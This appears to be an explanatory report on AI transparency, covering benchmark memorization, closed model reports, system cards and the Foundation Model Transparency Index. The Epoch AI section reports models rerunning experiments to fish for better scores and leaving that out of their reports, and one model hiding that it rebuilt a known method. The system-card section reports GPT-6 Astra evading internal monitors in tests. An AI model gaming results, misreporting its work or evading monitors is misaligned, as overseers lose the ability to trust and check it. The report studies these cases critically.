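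Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60% of their text. Shao and colleagues measured a lower starting score, 49.4%, with the complete questions. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison also shows how misleading that starting score was. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better on complete questions without the official chat template, a standard layout for conversations. Much of the apparent gain from training brought the model back to the level it could already reach without the template.

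Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same concern, arguing that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had compared their trained models with starting scores that were too low. They said a training method that supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that small changes in formatting can shift the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models considerably. Shao and colleagues had themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the score.

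To test random rewards without memorized answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems at a time and tested it on another 300. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

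### Weighing the two explanations

Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization was the main cause of the random-reward gains, and that they have ruled out Qwen's general strength in mathematics as an explanation. They show convincingly that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, but their evidence about the cause is weaker. The arithmetic problems are calculations already written out, so a habit of setting up a problem in code probably helps much less than on MATH-500. The answers were also long decimals, and the researchers had to give partial rewards for close results. With these differences, random rewards might have failed on the arithmetic problems even if Qwen had never seen a question from MATH-500.

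The AIME, an American mathematics competition, offers a fairer comparison because its questions are similar each year. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the 2024 score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the memorization explanation well, since Qwen could complete some of the 2024 questions but none from 2025. However, each year's set has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions, and the 2025 set may have been harder.

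Shao and colleagues report that Qwen could still solve questions from common benchmarks when they changed the numbers, which suggests that it was not just reciting answers. But when they reworded the story around a question, it stopped writing code. A model that had memorized the method along with the question might behave this way.

The two explanations also overlap. Both involve clipping, which Wu and colleagues argue strengthened memorized answers because the model already gave them a high probability. They also found that Qwen's answers to cut-off questions sometimes included working Python code, which suggests that the training data contained benchmark questions with solutions written in code. If so, Qwen's tendency to write code and its memorized answers may have come from the same documents.

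Memorization probably accounts for a large part of the gain on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how large. *Checking the Checkers*, a review published in October 2026, still calls the question open. It adds a third explanation, that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. The research behind this explanation found clipping too weak to produce the effect and saw gains in models from other families. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen do not reflect a real improvement in capability. Both teams recommend testing new methods on several model families.

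### What open weights could not settle

Neither team could have done this work without Qwen2.5's open weights, which let them retrain the model with any reward they chose, count how often it wrote code and measure the probability of each token. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the pre-training data, which the weights do not reveal.

With that data, researchers could search for the 500 questions, count how many came with solutions, and check whether those solutions used Python. They could then train a second model without these pages and reward it at random. If the gain disappeared, memorization or the coding habit would be the likely cause, and removing one kind of page at a time could distinguish between them. Pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model again would be expensive, but a smaller model might show the effect.

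Alibaba had published an overlap analysis for the previous generation, Qwen2, and was one of the nine developers that met the standard set by Zhang and colleagues. But an analysis of one model can't establish how much overlap the next one has, and outsiders can't use a company's summary to search for anything the company didn't think to look for.

Fully open models, such as the recent Olmo 3, avoid this difficulty. Shao and colleagues hoped that OLMo's public training data would help others trace where reasoning habits come from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has since used random rewards on a version of OLMo-2. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens in only one of two groups. The groups' results differed sharply. Since the training inputs contained no real questions,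 the model could not have been practising memorized answers to them. The instruction may have been enough to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random rewards then strengthened. This makes it less likely that memorization explains every such gain, though it does not show what happened in Qwen.

### Testing invention on a method the model already knows

Epoch AI encountered a different kind of overlap when it tested whether models can invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their results with the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither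 model had seen the SDPO paper.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also slowed training. After adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better number, much as a company might choose the luckiest of several variants on Chatbot Arena. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

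While Epoch AI was preparing its results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report cited no earlier method as the basis for its work, but its logs showed that it had searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye concluded that most of its score came from memorization. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO, but stopped after several failed experiments. Even the models that were familiar with the method or received the paper did not match the original result, so the test still measured how well models could carry out an idea, but no longer whether they could come up with it.

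A search for benchmark questions in the training data would not have revealed this problem, because the overlap was a research paper that described the solution. Epoch AI could recognize it because it had the models' logs and knew which method to look for. Someone who saw only GPT-6 Astra's report and score could have wrongly concluded that the model invented the method. If OpenAI let outsiders search its training data, they could check for the SDPO paper, though they would need to know which earlier work to search for.

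## The GPT-4 report and the companies' reasons for withholding details

OpenAI used to publish many of the details about its own models that outsiders lacked about Qwen. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and training settings and listed its data sources. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out nearly all of this, citing competition and safety. Companies now also worry that competitors will copy their models by training on the models' answers. These are good reasons to keep a full training recipe secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold test settings or the overlap between training data and benchmarks.

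### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. The largest was GPT-3. For each model, the paper gave the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between adjustments to its weights) and the learning rate (which controls how large those adjustments are). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives much less detail about its model.

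| Detail | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide | "Transformer-style" |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | Totals, with the method of calculation | Withheld |
| Training data | 300 billion tokens from five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data, mostly from before the end of September 2021 |
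| Training method | Batch sizes, learning rates and other settings | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning from human feedback |

With the GPT-3 figures, an outsider can estimate how much computation it would take to train a similar model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³. Nobody outside OpenAI had the figures to do the same for GPT-4. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), published the same month as the GPT-4 report, used one of the report's graphs to estimate that the model was trained on about 28 trillion tokens, 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported.

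GPT-3 was not fully open either. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training data, and the GPT-3 paper described two of the five data sources only as collections of books from the internet. But Brown and colleagues disclosed that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

OpenAI explained in one sentence why it withheld the details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to give more details to unnamed third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

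### Which GPT-4 claims outsiders could check

The report gave more detail about tests. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which put it in roughly the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI took its exams from public or commercially available material, and it published sample prompts, temperatures and the dates of the model versions. Someone with access to the same version could have repeated many of these tests, at least approximately. But OpenAI used several versions, one from March 1 for multiple-choice questions, one from February 23 for written answers and one from the previous December for a biology olympiad.

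The benchmark scores were harder to check. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU came from the base model, while the public used a version that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the further-trained version 74.0%, but their scores on one chemistry exam differed by 13 points. OpenAI also reported that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that the further training weakened this match, but outsiders would have needed the base model to test this.

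To measure overlap, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each test question and searched the pre-training data for them. It found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT law school test, 25% of the programming problems in HumanEval and about 0.6% of MMLU. GPT-4 got 84% of the unmatched LSAT questions right but 64% of the matched ones, so the overlap does not seem to have raised that score. OpenAI also disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on practice questions from GSM-8K, a mathematics benchmark. Readers need to know this to interpret GPT-4's 92% score on that benchmark.

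OpenAI did not run this search on the human-feedback data. The search turned up no overlap with Codeforces problems, but researchers later saw signs that GPT-4 had memorized some of them. GPT-4's overall rating on the site was nonetheless below the fifth percentile. Outsiders could criticize OpenAI's method but couldn't repeat the search without the training data.

Outsiders had even less chance of checking OpenAI's main claim about its training method. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, using the formula

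L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here L is the model's prediction error and C is the computing power used to train it. OpenAI fitted the constants a, b and c to the small models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and argued that such forecasts are important for safety. But its graph shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the test data was OpenAI's internal code. Readers can see that the points lie close to the curve, but they can't recalculate the curve or tell whether OpenAI left any models out.

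### Competition

A training recipe comes from experiments that a competitor would otherwise have to pay for. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that very large training runs are too expensive to tune directly, so it relied on methods that behave predictably as models grow. Suppose Heron's developer spends $60 million on small experiments and $100 million on the final training run. A competitor with the recipe could skip most of the experiments and perhaps months of work, while the developer would gain little from publishing it.

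The GPT-3 paper provides some support for this argument. Li notes in *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism* that Meta's research lab and Stanford produced open replicas of GPT-3, and the published settings probably helped them. However, the replicas were several versions behind the best models when they appeared, which suggests that publishing the details did OpenAI limited harm. Li, who researches language models, blames the secrecy on capitalism rather than safety and argues that it restricts what kinds of AI people build.

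Some supporters of openness accept that it would have serious drawbacks. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, favours letting outsiders see everything that a company's own researchers can see, apart from the weights and some sensitive data. She acknowledges that this would essentially wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

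The argument is stronger for details that would teach a competitor more. OpenAI withheld all information about hardware in 2023, but when it launched GPT-6 Astra it announced that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. It evidently no longer considers every hardware detail too valuable to publish. An overlap figure would help a competitor even less. A company might still want to hide a high figure because it makes a score look less impressive, but that would protect its reputation rather than its investment in research.

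### Safety

One safety concern is that people could use the details to build a model without safeguards. When testers asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical, it gave them the steps, but the released version refused. Someone who followed OpenAI's method but left out the safety training might get a model like the early version. They would also need the data and enormous computing power, so few organisations could have done it in 2023. The concern is greater for published weights, because people can run and modify them at much lower cost and the developer can't take them back.

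Another concern is that shared details speed up every developer and leave less time to make models safe. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own product in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from Claude Fable 5's system card about a safeguard that made the model less helpful with building advanced language models. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips and the software for large training runs. Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which ban using Claude to develop competing models.

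Users would not have been able to see when this safeguard was active, so a researcher testing how well Fable 5 did AI research could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. Anthropic later revised the safeguard.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Cotra says METR had to show that each question it asked AI companies was clearly connected to the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering problems that nobody had thought of. The companies could also redact their answers, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence.

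METR asked whether any models had an architecture that let them reason in an internal form instead of in English, which would make their reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said no. These answers are useful information about architecture, but they give competitors almost no help in building a better model. The main limitation is that readers have to trust the companies.

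### Copying

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to imitate them. Answers that include the strong model's reasoning are especially useful because the second model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 lists distillation attempts, along with cybersecurity and biology, as areas where the company has special safeguards.

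OpenAI's own practice shows the value of such answers. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained the model partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and also used specialized models from third parties.

This is a good reason to withhold large collections of a model's private reasoning, but a less convincing one for withholding test results. If Heron's developer published the model's final answers to 500 chemistry questions, a copier would gain little, since anyone can collect far more answers by paying to use the model. The developer could publish those answers and their marks without the private reasoning.

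### Which details the three reasons cover

| Detail | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|
| Full training recipe and code | Strong, on grounds of competition and, for very capable models, safety |
| Private reasoning | Strong for large collections, because of copying |
| Architecture and size | Moderate, on grounds of competition, but weaker once competitors have caught up |
| Names of data sources | Moderate, on grounds of competition |
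| Total training compute | Weak, because outsiders often publish estimates anyway |
| Overlap with benchmarks | Very weak |
| Test settings and model version | Very weak, unless the settings include valuable private software |

A company that used private software to get a score could also publish a score from a public harness. Legal risk is a separate motive for secrecy about data, and xAI has made trade-secret and free-speech arguments in court. The three reasons apply mostly to publication and are less persuasive against showing details in confidence to an independent inspector. OpenAI seemed to accept this when it promised to consult third parties about GPT-4.

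### Closed models as scientific baselines

Researchers often use a leading model as a baseline for new work, so once GPT-4 was the strongest language model, reviewers had reason to ask how any new technique compared with it. In April 2023, the language researcher Anna Rogers argued that reviewers should not require this comparison. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her proposed rule that anything "not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline".

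Suppose a student develops a technique that raises an open model's score on a reading test from 60% to 70%, and GPT-4 gets 75%. GPT-4 may have scored higher because it has a better design, because it was trained on far more data, or because that data included the test questions. The student can't find out which, and so can learn very little about the technique from the comparison. The open model without the technique is a better baseline.

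Ignoring closed models is also risky, because a researcher could spend a year on a problem that a commercial product already solves. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model's score as an unstable upper baseline that shows what is possible but not why. They also recommend studying commercial systems when the question is how AI affects the people who use it. Rogers's rule allows these uses, since it only stops reviewers from requiring the comparison. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues would go further and let reviewers reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing these problems.

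Some experiments are impossible on a system that returns only text. For example, researchers can test a model's grasp of the physical world by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible next words. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead, and researchers check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water." Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights.

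### Models that change or disappear

Besides the early GPT-3.5 versions, researchers have also lost Codex, a closed OpenAI model that writes code. OpenAI released it in August 2021 and later withdrew it from general use. Nearly a hundred papers used Codex, and Blankvoort (2026) says in *The benefits of open-source AI* that this dependence on a closed model made many of the studies impossible to reproduce.

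A government, rather than the developer, may decide whether a model stays available. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, shortly after its release, because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. A researcher halfway through an experiment on the model would have had to stop. The model was back by July, when visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on its answers.

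Changes to a model that stays online are harder to notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. A reader who compares two system cards could mistake an update to the old model, or a change in the test, for a difference between the old model and the new one. OpenAI does log changes to the card. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench because it had set up the test wrongly.

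Companies could solve much of this problem by giving every version a permanent name and keeping old versions available to researchers for a fixed period. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that reliably guaranteed this. Doing so would cost money, and a company might reasonably restrict access to an old version with weak safeguards, but it would not have to reveal how it trained the model.

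### What the 2026 system cards contain

Companies now publish much more about safety than OpenAI did in 2023, including some unflattering results. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But the card's section on data and training contains only a few general sentences about "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning, and omits the model's architecture, size and training compute.

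Many of the safety results are also impossible to reproduce. For example, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Outsiders have neither the tasks nor the monitoring system that raised the flags.

OpenAI reveals more about the training data in the summary it published for the European Union. It used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion would be reported the same way. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the websites it collected by type, such as patent repositories and government resources. The GPT-3 paper was more specific, although OpenAI was not required to publish such a summary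 in 2020.

The summary does contain a date that matters for testing. OpenAI gives developers a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but it collected some of the training data as late as August. A tester who relied on the April date might assume that the model had not seen a benchmark published in June, when it could have.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is 319 pages long but describes the training data in similarly general terms, as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does explain that the two products are a single model with different safeguards, which helps readers judge whether a score applies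 to the version they can use.

Google uses a more regular format with fixed headings, which at least make gaps easier to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information about training data than earlier cards had given. Google DeepMind's July 2026 card for a robotics model has separate headings for architecture, training data and hardware. The first two sections mostly refer readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that the robotics model is based on. The hardware section names Google's Tensor Processing Units.

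### What is missing from Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models going back to 1950 and tries to find or estimate each one's training compute, parameter count and amount of training data. It counts 1,102 of them as notable. A model qualifies if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark or has more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users.

On December 2, 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the notable models had no figure for training compute. The sizes of those models may still be known, and their developers may have disclosed other details. For the other half, some of the figures are Epoch AI's own estimates rather than developers' disclosures. The highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, or roughly 3,000 times the total for GPT-3.

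An outsider can estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the training run. If 100,000 chips each averaged 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, they would perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations in about 109 days. But if the run lasted only half as long, this estimate would be twice the true total. An error of that size may be acceptable for comparing models that are years apart, but it is too large for checking a company's claim that a new technique cut its training costs by 20%.

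Secrecy may not explain all of the missing half, because the database goes back to 1950 and includes many old models whose developers may never have recorded how much computing power they used. But Our World in Data notes that many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones. Their developers almost certainly know the figure, so secrecy is the most likely reason it is missing.

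## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what thirteen companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main model, covering 100 details such as training compute. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. In the latest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. This range suggests that companies have considerable choice about what they disclose, although IBM's model was far smaller than the leading ones.

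### How the index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, tests and release, and 36 cover its use after release.

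Six indicators matter most for checking a claim. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists the full scoring rules beside IBM's answers.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed architecture | A description that would let an outsider build the same network | 5 companies |
| Data replicability | A list of all training data that is public or available from third parties, and where to get it | IBM |
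| Training stages | A clear and complete description of every stage | About half |
| Code access | Code that lets others train and run the model | IBM |
| Reproducible ability tests | Open-source code and prompts for reproducing all the results | AI21 Labs and IBM |
| Train-test overlap | The overlap for every benchmark the company reports, and how it measured it | Nobody |

The researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. They compiled reports on six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. Two researchers scored each item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after the companies were given a chance to reply.

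A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering. For the six companies without their own reports, the AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The researchers added these findings, but both searches may have missed other public statements. Small gaps, such as the one between Google's 41 points and Amazon's 39, are weak evidence that one company is more transparent than another.

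### The December 2025 scores

| Company | Model | Weights | Customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Both | 35 |
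| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Both | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Consumers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for these disclosures, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for the final training run or the cost of the model. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

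General descriptions often earn no points. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI describes o3's training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers. It scored zero for disclosing its data acquisition methods. The description leaves unclear whether OpenAI also trained o3 on material generated by other models.

Every company except Midjourney published results on its model's abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs earned the point for letting outsiders reproduce them. No company earned the point for train-test overlap, which requires an overlap figure for every benchmark the company reports. Nine developers had met the looser standard that Zhang and colleagues set in 2024. IBM said it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models and promised to do so for Granite 4.

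Developers that release their weights averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, the same as the closed developers other than Writer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes openness, which means releasing the weights, from transparency about a company's practices, and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

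Business-focused companies averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for companies that serve both markets and 23 for the two consumer-focused ones. In the index, a company counts as business-focused if it offers only a programming interface to its model, consumer-focused if it offers only a phone app, and mixed if it offers both. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask about the data and safety tests. That seems plausible, but Amazon's 39 points show that having business customers does not guarantee a high score.

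### Whether companies became more secretive

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports this 17-point decrease, much of which came from changes in the index and in the companies it covered.

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the procedure changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but companies could now submit their own reports. In these reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

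In 2025 the researchers added 55 indicators, revised 36 and kept 9 unchanged. They also made some rules stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The four companies that joined the index that year averaged 22 points. The share of invited companies that submitted reports fell from 74% to 30%.

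Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about five or six points. Even that comparison is imperfect because most of the questions had changed. Within this group, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

The drop in participation probably lowered some scores too. Companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and those that did not averaged 25. Companies that did not submit reports may simply be more secretive, so Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The smaller gap suggests that the reports themselves account for much of the difference in overall scores, although six indicators are a small sample.

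Individual disclosures are better evidence of a change in behaviour. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had used 6 × 10²³ calculations and 1.2 trillion tokens to train its model, but in 2025 it gave neither figure for its new one. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but stopped naming a provider. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used and the total hours, but no longer the number of chips. These reversals don't always reflect a company's overall direction. AI21 Labs' score, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. OpenAI later announced how many chips it had used to train GPT-6 Astra.

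Stanford does not appear to have released a 2026 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) was published in a journal in 2026, so citations with that date refer to the 2025 edition. The scores therefore describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, and nearly all of those models now have successors.

European rules on training-data summaries may have only a modest effect on scores in the next edition, which the researchers expected them to raise. A company earns the point for data size only if it gives a figure to at least one significant digit, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text.

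### Companies' reasons for staying out

Seven companies declined to take part: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues report some of the companies' reasons without attributing them. One company did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said its team was too busy, which is believable, since companies had four weeks to collect answers to 100 questions from different departments. A third said this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers, which is hard to accept because the three highest scorers also focus on business customers.

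Companies that took part also explained some of their gaps. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 30 indicators. Besides the usual concerns about competition and security, it said that details about training data could help people poison that data, for example by planting harmful material on websites Google collects from. This is a reason not to name particular websites, but it hardly applies to the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Google also noted that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.

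Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data, and in 2025 Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Companies that spend heavily on computing power may also keep the details secret because they see it as an advantage over competitors. Similar incentives may explain why companies say more about their models' abilities than about the risks, since good benchmark results attract customers while a published risk could be used against the company in court.

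### What IBM's score proves

IBM earned all 34 points for resources. It named four firms that license data to it, which no other company in the index did. It reported training the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0 on 768 chips with 5.66 × 10²³ calculations, and estimated the model's cost at about $10 million. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, also disclosed its computing power and costs. These examples show that companies can disclose such details despite copyright law and competition.

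One could reply that IBM competes in a different market. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra is about 1,700 times IBM's figure, so an equally detailed account from OpenAI would give away the results of much more expensive research. IBM also gains from being open, since transparency was one of Granite's selling points from the beginning, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

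This reply is convincing for a full training recipe, but not for overlap figures or test prompts. Competition among top developers doesn't rule out all disclosure about computing either. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, disclosed its hardware and how long the final training run took.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the range of scores that organisational choice is a core factor in how much companies disclose. The range alone can't establish this, because the companies also differ in size, customers and how much they could lose by disclosing. IBM shows that a company can choose to disclose a great deal, but OpenAI would probably lose more by doing the same.

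### What a score cannot show

The researchers check a company's statements against the scoring rules, not against its internal records. IBM reported that training took 120 days and 832,102 chip-hours, but running all 768 chips continuously for 120 days would have taken about 2.2 million chip-hours. Pauses or periods with fewer chips could explain the difference, but IBM did not mention any and still earned the points. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because IBM published the numbers.

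A company's answers can also be true but of limited use to a researcher. IBM earned the point for replicable data even though some of the datasets it assembled itself are not public. The rule for code access does not require the released code to match what the company used internally. The index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored, but IBM's training figures are for Granite 3.0 and do not cover the later version's further training.

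IBM answered that others could reproduce its test results with common software such as EleutherAI's harness. It did not specify a version or settings, although such details had considerably affected LLaMA's MMLU scores.

A company can earn some points by explaining what it has not done. One indicator covers whether the company measured the effect of its safety training. IBM earned the point by replying that it had not tested the model before that training because a base model is unsuited to such tests. The next indicator covers the code and prompts needed to reproduce those measurements, and IBM received no point for the same answer.

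EleutherAI had criticised the 2023 edition on similar grounds, arguing that the index mostly measured how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 had scored 48, including half the points for training methods and basic model information, though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about either. The critics had a stake in the scores, because they had worked on the open model BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought the index had scored it unfairly. Stanford's centre also has ties to companies, including partnerships with Google and IBM, which it says did not affect the scores.

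The 2025 edition addresses part of this criticism. OpenAI now gets no points for information about the model itself, and a company has to release code and prompts before its tests count as reproducible. But every indicator still has the same weight, so a company gets as many points for publishing an organisation chart as it would for reporting train-test overlap.

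## DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3: what fuller disclosure contains and what it allows

The transparency index counts the details a company publishes, but it doesn't measure whether outsiders can use them to check a claim. Two models from 2025 show why the kind of disclosure matters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January and a peer-reviewed paper about it in September, but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November with its data, code and intermediate versions. Other laboratories can try R1's method using the paper, but with Olmo 3 they can also search the training data for the source of the model's abilities.

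### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's main claim was that a model can learn to reason through trial and error, without people writing out solutions for it to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that they trained in this way from an existing base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the average for the group, m, and divided by the standard deviation, s:

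A = (r − m)/s.

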